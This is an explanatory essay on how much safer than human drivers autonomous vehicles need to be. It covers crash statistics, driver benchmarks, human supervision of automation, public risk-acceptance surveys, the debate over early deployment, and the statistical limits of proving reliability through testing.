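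Under-reporting matters most for small collisions. Two people who scrape bumpers often exchange phone numbers and drive off, but an American driverless-car company has to report any contact that causes damage. The National Safety Council estimates that there were 13.1 million US crashes in 2024, while police records show 6.18 million. Comparing a company's complete log with police records therefore makes its cars look worse than they are. The size of the correction needed is uncertain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of damage-only crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and the company acknowledges that a national estimate may not suit each city. Under-reporting has little effect on counts of deaths, but deaths are much rarer.

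How safe a human driver is also depends on the age of the car. Cars with low-speed automatic emergency braking had 38% fewer rear-end crashes than similar cars without it, so a driverless car could be safer than the average car on the road but no safer than a new car driven by a person. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* records that some respondents to a British consultation wanted to compare driverless cars with an average driver in a modern car with driver assistance.

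### Average, careful and attentive drivers

Drunk and speeding drivers raise the average death rate considerably. In 2024, 30% of US road deaths occurred in crashes with a driver over the usual alcohol limit, and 29% in crashes that involved speeding. Excluding the alcohol-related deaths lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. Excluding the speeding deaths as well brings it to between 0.49 and 0.83, depending on how many crashes involved both. A benchmark based on sober drivers who don't speed might therefore be 30% to 59% stricter than the average.

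This calculation is rough. It excludes deaths involving drunk drivers but includes the miles those drivers covered, which makes careful drivers look slightly safer than they are. It also excludes crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, a risk that careful drivers can't fully avoid and that driverless cars face too.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* separately describes the two qualities of Britain's careful and competent driver. Careful drivers are unimpaired, pay attention, follow the rules and adapt to conditions. Competent drivers anticipate what others will do, keep control in bad weather and cope with situations they haven't met before. A machine already meets much of the requirement for carefulness, since it does not drink or look at a phone. The doubt is about its competence, so a statistical benchmark that only removes drunk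 and distracted people tests the machine on carefulness, where it is already strong.

The call for evidence also describes two ways to make the comparison. One uses crash rates across whole populations, and the other puts the machine and a model of a good driver through the same situations. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a simple model of this kind. Its driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared. With these values, the EU's formula for cut-ins gives a threshold of about 2.5 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h, compared with 1.64 seconds for the machine. A car that meets the EU's condition therefore avoids some collisions that the model driver would not.

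Waymo's reference model is more elaborate. The company calls it NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired and has eyes always on the conflict. Its reaction time isn't fixed. The model starts from what a driver would expect, say that the car ahead will keep moving, and responds once enough evidence has built up against that expectation. Reactions are quick when the danger is obvious and slower when it develops gradually. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), a team at Waymo, placed the model in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, in the position of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 62.5% of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. (Waymo's own system avoided 75%.)

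The Department for Transport thinks such an "ideal human driver" may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. The model is stricter in one respect, because nobody pays attention every second for a whole career. But it covers only the timing and force of a driver's response to a conflict they have already noticed. It does not test whether a driver understands a row of cones or a police officer's hand signal, the situations behind Waymo's November recalls. Waymo built the model and the car being compared with it, so an outside check of the model's assumptions would be useful.

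### Human error and the 88% claim

The Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (June 2026) states that technology "could cut out human error altogether" and that drivers contribute to 88% of reported collisions. Stanford CIS (2013), a law and technology centre, lists studies from 1979 to 2001 that put the share between 90% and 99%.

The British 88% comes from police records for 2020. An officer who attends a collision can select up to six contributory factors from a list of 77. The Department for Transport's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties* calls these choices largely subjective. Officers can choose factors without a full investigation, and the factors don't assign blame. Officers recorded factors for only 66% of the collisions reported in 2020. If the 88% refers to that group, police noted a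 human error in about 58% of all reported collisions.

The percentage also depends on which factors count as human error. Police listed "driver error or reaction" in 66% of their reports from 2018 to 2020, according to Fleet World's *Rise in road collisions resulting in death or serious injury*. The 88% must therefore include other categories, presumably ones such as recklessness, inexperience and drink.

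Later investigation changes many of the contributory factors that police first record. The Department for Transport's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* (2023) compared the original records of 1,053 fatal collisions in 2021 with what police concluded at least 18 months afterwards. Police had dropped or changed 36% of the original factors, and 41% of those on the final list were new. "Failed to look properly" fell from 27% of collisions to 22%, while exceeding the speed limit rose from 19% to 24%. The overall ranking of factors hardly changed, so the original records are still useful for national patterns, but they are a poor guide to the cause of a particular crash.

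Human error is still common, but the larger mistake is to read 88% as the share of collisions that automation would prevent. A crash can have several contributory factors, and removing one may not prevent it. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, points out that police often record poor road or vehicle design as a driver's mistake. The error may also be another driver's. Automating a car does not stop a van driver from running a red light and hitting it. Automated vehicles will also make errors. People contribute to most crashes partly because they do nearly all the driving, and if machines did it all, they would contribute to most of the remaining crashes.

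The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, estimated the share of crashes that automation would prevent. Its researchers examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes and found that a third resulted solely from failures of perception or from a driver who was incapacitated (Claims Journal, 2020). They assumed that a fully automated fleet would prevent these. The other human errors were mostly matters of judgement, such as driving too fast for the conditions, which automated cars could repeat if their designers allowed it. The estimate of a third therefore applies if automated cars drive too much like people (IIHS, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, 2020).

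Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry-backed group, objected that automated cars would also obey speed limits and traffic law. According to Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*, this raises the share of avoidable crashes to 72% on the institute's data. The objection is fair, but it assumes companies will accept slower journeys. Neither figure accounts for the new crashes that automated cars would cause.

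### How people come to be trusted

Society lets people drive on little evidence that they are safe. The British practical test takes about 40 minutes, and one serious fault fails the candidate. RoSPA's 2025 response to the Department for Transport cites estimates of one serious or fatal collision per one to two million miles of driving, and a typical lifetime total of 285,000 miles. Most drivers, careful or not, will never have such a collision, so the test cannot measure how often a candidate would. One in five new drivers crashes within a year of passing.

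Other professions have stricter requirements. Airline captains generally need at least 1,500 flight hours, a type rating (training and a test on the aircraft model they will fly) and regular simulator checks for as long as they fly. Trainee surgeons first watch, then operate with a senior surgeon beside them, then with one within call, and only later alone. The senior surgeon decides how much of each operation to hand over and can take back control.

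The threat of legal liability also gives human operators a reason to be careful. A person whose careless driving or surgery injures somebody can be liable for negligence, and inexperience is no excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. Under Britain's new act, a company is responsible for how its automated vehicle drives, which gives the company a reason to be careful but does not deter the software itself.

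A 40-minute driving test works for people because the examiner already knows a great deal about the candidate. Anyone old enough to take it has spent 17 years learning that children run after balls, that ice is slippery and that a policeman's raised hand means stop. A smooth merge onto a busy road is therefore evidence of judgement that the test doesn't examine. Candidates are also afraid of crashing and tend to slow down when confused. A person changes little from one day to the next, and an examiner's mistake puts only one bad driver on the road.

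Each of these assumptions can fail for a machine. A network can merge perfectly because its training data contained a million merges, yet fail to interpret a raised hand. It may also assign high confidence to wrong answers. An update can replace the driving system overnight, and one mistaken pass would license every copy. Developers can also tune a system to the test, much as a learner memorises the local routes, but far more thoroughly. British agencies have nonetheless adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. A failure on such a test is informative, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safe driving than it would be for a human learner.

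One response is to license machines in stages. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a process modelled on drug approval. A vehicle would move from simulation to limited, closely monitored use, and then to wider use as evidence accumulates. California already issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service.

The objection to staged deployment is that each stage shows only how a machine behaves in that stage. A learner who has driven for a year in daylight can use most of that skill at night, but an autonomous car with a clean record on quiet streets may never have met the hazard that would make it fail on a freeway. RoSPA notes that nobody has settled how long a good record must last before a regulator grants or renews authorisation. Stages are still useful because they limit how many people a hidden fault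 can affect. But moving a machine to the next stage requires evidence about that stage's hazards, which time in the previous stage doesn't provide.

### People as the backup

Many autonomous systems rely on a human supervisor who is ready to take over. Experiments give little reason to expect that supervisor to notice failures reliably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers carry out simulated flying tasks while also checking an automated engine monitor for failures. The volunteers caught about 82% of the monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People tend to check a machine less when it behaves consistently, so making a machine more consistent can make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain.

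Human supervisors can fail to prevent a crash, even when they are watching the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) put 76 drivers on a test track in a car that steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly for about half an hour, and told them they remained responsible. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object, which the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit it, many of them with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the object, because they had expected the car to deal with it. Uber's test car had a human supervisor at the wheel when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

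When a car asks its driver to take over, the time needed varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The quickest took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, or about 60 and 800 metres of road at 70 miles per hour. A designer who plans for the average takeover time will therefore leave slower drivers without enough road. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds' notice of an obstacle reacted sooner than those given seven, but checked their mirrors less and braked more.

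Skills also fade with disuse, though unevenly. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument, which are the skills a supervisor most needs when automation fails.

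These studies used simulators and test tracks, and professionals with good training and short shifts may do better than volunteers. Still, the results matter for any safety calculation that counts a human as a second layer of protection. Suppose a car's automation fails dangerously once in 10,000 trips, and its supervisor misses 28% of those failures, as on the test track. Together they would fail about once in 36,000 trips. To reach one in a million, the supervisor would have to catch 99 failures out of 100, typically after thousands of trips without one.

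## How much safer than humans people want machines to be

The public may find a machine unacceptable even if it fails only as often as a person does. Researchers have studied why since the late 1960s, when nuclear power was new.

### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, measured in money. He concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities people choose, such as skiing, as from ones that others impose on them, such as electricity generation. Researchers call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people find acceptable from what they do. As Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, it treats a new technology as acceptable if it is no riskier than an existing one with similar benefits. By that standard,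 a driverless car would only need to be as safe as human drivers.

The assumption that people are content with the risks they run is weak. Somebody who lives ten miles from work and has no bus will drive whatever the death rate. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) therefore asked people directly what risks they would accept, a method known as expressed preference. Their respondents tolerated less risk from technologies that seemed unfamiliar, involuntary or beyond their control. Liu and colleagues cite this study and a 2016 follow-up for the finding that driving would have to be five to eight times safer before lay people called its risk acceptable.

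These factors make driverless cars harder to accept. A driver who becomes a passenger swaps a familiar risk that feels controllable for an unfamiliar one that doesn't. Pedestrians never chose the risk from cars, but they have some idea of what a human driver will do. Britain already treats imposed risks more strictly, with limits on tolerable risk ten times lower for the public than for workers.

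### Surveys of driverless cars

Few people can sensibly say how many times safer than a human a machine should be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, worked the number out indirectly. They showed 499 people in China a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, and asked how acceptable each was. One group rated deaths from human driving and the other rated deaths from driverless cars. They fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. Half the first group accepted one death a year per 480,000 people from human driving, while half the second group accepted one per 2 million from driverless cars, about a quarter of the rate for human driving.

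A later survey of 549 people in South Korea gave similar results. The table shows how many times safer than human driving each country's respondents implicitly wanted driverless cars to be, averaged over several levels of acceptance.

| Harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

These ratios are more believable than the death rates behind them. By their answers, half the Chinese respondents would accept human driving only if it killed about 90 times fewer people than it does, yet they presumably still cross roads and ride in cars. Such exaggeration affects both groups, so it partly cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. Neither sample represents its country, because the interviewers recruited people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations.

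Liu and colleagues then told 120 young Koreans about a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average driver. The participants found its risk as acceptable as an ordinary taxi's, though the driverless taxi still frightened them more. The researchers took this as support for the figure of four to five times as safe. But they didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, which participants might have found just as acceptable.

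Americans were just as demanding when asked directly. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with a total of 4,566 people. In the first, only 11% would ride in a driverless car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. This may be partly because people think they drive well. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, so a car slightly safer than average would seem to them no improvement on their own driving.

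This belief could be true, because drunk and reckless drivers raise the average risk so much that most people can be safer than average. The second study ruled out this explanation by asking people to rank themselves against other drivers. The median answer was the 76th percentile, although only half of drivers can be above the 50th.

The third study tested whether overconfidence causes the high demands. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants lowered their own ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human taxi drivers. Their demands on driverless cars did not change measurably, so overconfidence may accompany the demand for very safe machines without causing much of it. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a taxi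 driver. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer that performs as well as a human or better.

British respondents seem easier to satisfy. DG Cities, a consultancy, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024. The results, which Suraci describes in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, depend heavily on how the car compares with a competent and careful driver:

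| Safety of the car | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

More than half of the British respondents would use a slightly safer car, while only 11% of the Americans would ride in one that was 10% safer, although the British comparison was with a better driver. The wording probably explains much of this difference. The Americans chose a minimum on a scale that ended at "all accidents eliminated", which makes 10% look small, whereas "slightly safer" sounds like a success. If a regulator took a threshold from either survey, it would partly reflect how the questionnaire was designed.

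The British respondents also underestimated the danger they were comparing the car with. On average, they guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, but the official figure was 29,711.

People are less favourable to driverless vehicles when a poll doesn't specify how safe they are. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) reports that 71% of 2,050 UK adults surveyed in March 2026 would prefer a taxi with a human driver, while 8% would prefer a driverless one. Half of those aged 65 and over saw no benefit in driverless cars, compared with 18% of those under 35. But 29% of adults said they would probably use one to get home after a night out, so some people who prefer a human driver would apparently accept a machine if the alternative were a long wait.

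There is some evidence of the same reluctance in medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered people a free stress assessment, and 40% signed up when a doctor would do it but only 26% when a computer would, though the researchers described the two as equally accurate. A stress assessment is very different from surgery. Patients under anaesthetic can't object or take over, which should make autonomous surgery harder to accept, but they have no control over a human surgeon either.

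### The British workshops

A questionnaire gives people a few seconds to consider something they may never have thought about. Workshops give them longer. The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), published in June, covers six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, questioned an expert and discussed Britain's proposed benchmark, the careful and competent driver.

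Participants said that a careful and competent driver anticipates hazards, leaves space for cyclists and slows down on blind bends. Rural drivers added coping with horses and farm machinery, and reversing along single-track lanes. Hardly anyone brought up casualty rates, and most people kept their original opinion when the organisers presented some. Those who already thought well of British drivers considered the number of casualties small for so much traffic, while the others considered it large.

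A company can therefore have an excellent crash rate and still not meet these people's standards. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody doesn't affect the injury statistics, but no one in the workshops would have called it careful. Some of the qualities they wanted, such as common sense and intuition, are also hard to turn into requirements that engineers can check.

Before the workshops, 37.9% of participants considered the "careful and competent driver" benchmark reasonable, and afterwards 72.6% did. In between, the organisers had shown them a chart that placed this driver well above the average one. Most people rejected the average driver as a standard and accepted the benchmark once they understood it as something higher. The researchers recommend defining it as the standard of "the very best drivers". In British courts, however, "careful and competent" describes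 a standard that every licensed driver is supposed to reach, so participants may have approved a stricter standard than the one in the Act.

When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose injury and collision data from real use, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Nobody wanted manufacturers to set the standard. One driver in Leicester expected companies to make the cars excellent at first, "to get people hooked", and then let the quality slip.

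### Who gets the blame

Public reaction to a crash depends partly on whom people hold responsible. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most versions the car had two drivers, one in control and one ready to intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and responsibility from 0 to 100.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, with no reliable difference between people and machines. When both made mistakes, participants in the first two studies blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The gap was only 2.6 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants, so its size is uncertain. Participants also blamed a machine less for the same error when it had a human backup (59.5) than when it drove alone (75.6).

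By contrast, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across simple, novel and complex situations. Both drew the most blame for mistakes in simple situations, so machines may be blamed heavily for errors that look elementary to a person.

Because blame drops when a human shares control, companies have a reason to keep a supervisor in the car even if that person prevents few crashes. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation in cars with shared control, and suggest that national rules may work better than lawsuits.

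### The argument over early deployment

If people want cars several times safer than human drivers, someone has to decide whether to delay self-driving cars until they are that safe. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, estimates the harm such a delay would do. It compares a policy of allowing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with one of waiting for cars that are 75% or 90% safer.

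RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of Kalra and Groves's scenarios. In one, Americans can buy autonomous cars that are 10% safer than human drivers from 2020. The cars are 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

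Very little of this benefit comes from the early cars. If cars 10% safer than average had covered 1% of American miles in 2025, they would have prevented about 37 of that year's 36,640 deaths. Most of the lives are saved decades later, when the cars are much safer and far more common. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that early sales make the cars improve and spread sooner, which is plausible because developers learn from miles on the road. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that users must supply the rates at which the cars spread and improve, because the model doesn't predict them.

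A low safety threshold might slow improvement. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that if cars only have to be safer than the average human driver, manufacturers may not make them any safer than the rule requires.

Critics of early deployment also fear that crashes will turn the public against the technology. After fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to polls that Shariff and colleagues cite. Shariff and colleagues also describe experiments in which people reacted especially badly to harm from something meant to protect them. People offered two vaccines preferred one that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Companies that advertise driverless cars as life-saving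 invite the same reaction when a car kills somebody.

Kalra accepts much of this. She told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and perhaps lead to the most deaths of all, and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, but RAND states that he had no influence on the work.) The model has no separate input for a backlash, though a user could represent one as slower adoption. How long a backlash lasts is also unclear. In a recent survey cited in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), 61% of US drivers were afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle, slightly fewer than before the 2018 crashes, if the questions were comparable.

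Another reply to RAND is that an automated vehicle can reduce total harm while putting some people at greater risk. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the extra pedestrians die so that people in cars can be safer. Total harm can also fall when the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car, if automatic emergency braking accounts for the whole improvement.

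In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines American road deaths falling from 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every victim a child hit in a school crossing by a car running a red light. He argues that hardly anyone would find this acceptable, so total deaths can't be the only test. He proposes several separate requirements, and a vehicle must meet all of them. It must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, obey the rules of the road, drive defensively and avoid substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group.

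This deals with the problem of hidden victims but creates two others. If regulators divide road users into enough groups, some group will appear worse off by chance alone. Giving every group a veto could also block a vehicle that would save thousands of people in other groups. Koopman's word "substantive" leaves room for judgement about both problems, but the judgement is difficult. For example, a small extra risk to cyclists might be tolerable if an update can remove it within weeks, but much less so if it comes from the design of the sensors.

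Consent also matters. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an author who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial after as many deaths as driverless cars have caused. The comparison is incomplete because a trial also counts deaths among patients who don't get the drug, and the equivalent here is the people human drivers kill every day. But a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car, unlike a patient in a drug trial, hasn't agreed to take part.

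### Stated demands and actual use

All these surveys record what people say about cars that most of them have never ridden in. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could differ substantially, and cite anecdotes of nervous passengers who relax soon after the ride begins, sometimes too much. People in several American cities already pay for driverless taxis, but those customers chose to get in, so their behaviour reveals little about people who stayed away and even less about cyclists sharing the road. Most of the surveys didn't cover cyclists either, since they were mainly about riding in the car.

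People may not trust machines even when they are as safe as people say they want. Waymo reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which would make its cars about eleven times as safe by that measure, far more than the four to five times that people wanted in the Chinese survey. Yet in the survey cited by the Progressive Policy Institute, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. Some of the others may not have heard Waymo's figure, and some may not believe a company's claims about its own product.

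Disbelief could also explain part of the demand for a large multiple. Researchers tell respondents how safe the imaginary car is, but real passengers never know this for certain. When Liu and colleagues told students that a driverless car and a taxi driver had the same safety record, the students trusted the car less, and this lower trust accounted for most of the difference in the risk they would accept. The students may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have reasonably suspected that the figure for a new machine is less reliable than the one for human drivers. Someone who thinks a safety estimate could be wrong by a factor of four has good reason to ask for a car that is supposedly five times as safe as a human driver, even if they would accept one that was certain to be slightly safer.

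## What failure-free testing can prove

The possible error in a safety estimate depends on how much testing supports it. The best possible test result is no failures, and a short calculation gives the strongest safety claim that result can support.

Suppose that dangerous failures arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ. The probability of seeing none during an exposure T, which may be in hours, miles or operations, is e^(−λT). The analyst wants the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible. At 95% confidence, this is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

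> e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

If a robot arm works for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate is one per 1,000 hours. To show that it fails no more than once in 2,000 demands, the reactor shutdown would have to work about 6,000 times in a row. To show that it matches surgeons who injure the bile duct in three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury. The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 if there is one failure and 6.3 if there are two.

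The probability that the arm is that reliable also depends on what the analyst knew about it beforehand, so a 95% confidence bound does not mean that this probability is 95%.

The calculation assumes that the machine does not change during the test and that the test conditions occur about as often as they will in service, so testing on dry summer roads cannot support a claim about icy ones. It also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when one patch of fog can affect a whole fleet. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces this last assumption with a model in which one failure can change the probability of failure on the next run.

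### How far a car has to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the rule to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

No company was known to have 100 such cars at the time. Waymo's current fleet could cover the distance in under four months at that pace, and has already driven about that far. But Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could demonstrate safety before the public used its cars, and a taxi service accumulates miles by carrying the public.

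A fleet safer than human drivers can also fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

Other questions need far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock's figures show:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting reported injuries |
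|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

An estimated rate becomes more precise as the number of recorded events grows. A count of x events varies by chance by about √x, so estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

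If a car's true fatality rate is 20% lower than the human rate, five billion miles of testing would give only a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance. Detecting a 10% improvement with the same 80% chance would take about 51 billion miles. Kalra and Groves's model lets cars onto the road early once they are 10% safer than human drivers, so a regulator who adopted that threshold could not use death counts to check whether a car had met it.

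Even these distances assume that the human fatality rate is known exactly and constant. The rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so the benchmark would change during a long test.

### One failure in a billion hours

Testing would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on 1,000 machines.

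Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined the ways engineers hoped to shorten such a test in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach a target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions, and that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

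Engineers also hoped to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if the teams made similar mistakes, the versions might fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Tests can expose shared mistakes, but no feasible amount of testing can establish that the versions fail together only once in a billion hours.

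Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a belief and updates it with test results. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

> t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

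A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion. Debugging doesn't remove the need for such long tests, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are fixed first, and later fixes improve reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

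Both pairs of researchers argued that testing software before it enters service can't establish that it is this reliable, but neither claimed that such reliability is impossible. Butler and Finelli saw a choice between weaker requirements and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, whereas Littlewood and Strigini wanted to keep the probabilities because they show how much confidence is missing. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to certifying software by its development process when the requirement is numerical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure per 10,000 demands, and wrote that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

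A shorter prediction is much easier to support. By the formula above, a million hours without failure give a 95% chance of another 53,000 without failure. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes airliner certification this way. About 1,000 test flights can't support confidence in the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful type may make. Together with evidence from the aircraft's development, they can support confidence in a small fleet for six months. If that fleet has no failures, its record then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

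The risk still accumulates from stage to stage. For an observer with no other evidence, the chance of at least one failure returns to 50% by the time the fleet has doubled its experience.

### Using evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a machine before it goes on the road. Engineers may have proved its emergency braking correct, or tested it extensively in simulation. For a full Bayesian calculation, the assessor would have to turn this knowledge into a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anybody could justify those probabilities.

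Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and who specifies almost nothing else. Many starting beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. That belief places the remaining 10% of probability just above the human rate.

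If the goal is 95% confidence, an assessor who starts there needs no testing. One who starts with 90% confidence has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, roughly doubling them. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the starting belief, and a single death can overturn that belief. Under the ordinary rule, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises it from 69 million to about 1.6 billion for the assessor with 90% confidence. The increase is so large because a death would be extraordinarily unlikely if the car were nearly perfect, so it is strong evidence for the pessimistic possibility.

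To check the 90% figure, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar verification and counting how many turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. This would be a good check if the records existed, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was collecting such evidence, even on how often a property that engineers had "proved" was later found to be false. Without it, the saving of 206 million miles rests on expert opinion.

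### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles contain nothing dangerous, so testers can save time by simulating the few that do. In importance sampling, they make rare situations common in the simulation and then scale the results back to the real frequency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car cuts in dangerously close once in 100,000 miles, and that the simulated car hits it in one out of 1,000 simulated cut-ins. Cut-ins would then cause one collision per 100 million miles. A few thousand simulated cut-ins can produce several collisions, while seeing that many on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles.

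The accuracy of this estimate depends on the simulator and the assumed frequencies. If close cut-ins actually happen once in 20,000 miles, the risk is five times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that accelerated methods typically need validated models or very detailed data. Engineers can compare the assumed frequencies with fleet logs. They can also check the simulator by using it to predict track-test results in advance, and by replaying recorded near misses to see whether the simulated car does what the real one did.

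Situations that nobody thought to simulate are harder to check for. A lane closure missing from the catalogue adds no collisions to the simulated total, however dangerous it is. Testers can at least count how often real cars meet situations outside the catalogue, and a high count would be a reason to distrust the estimate.

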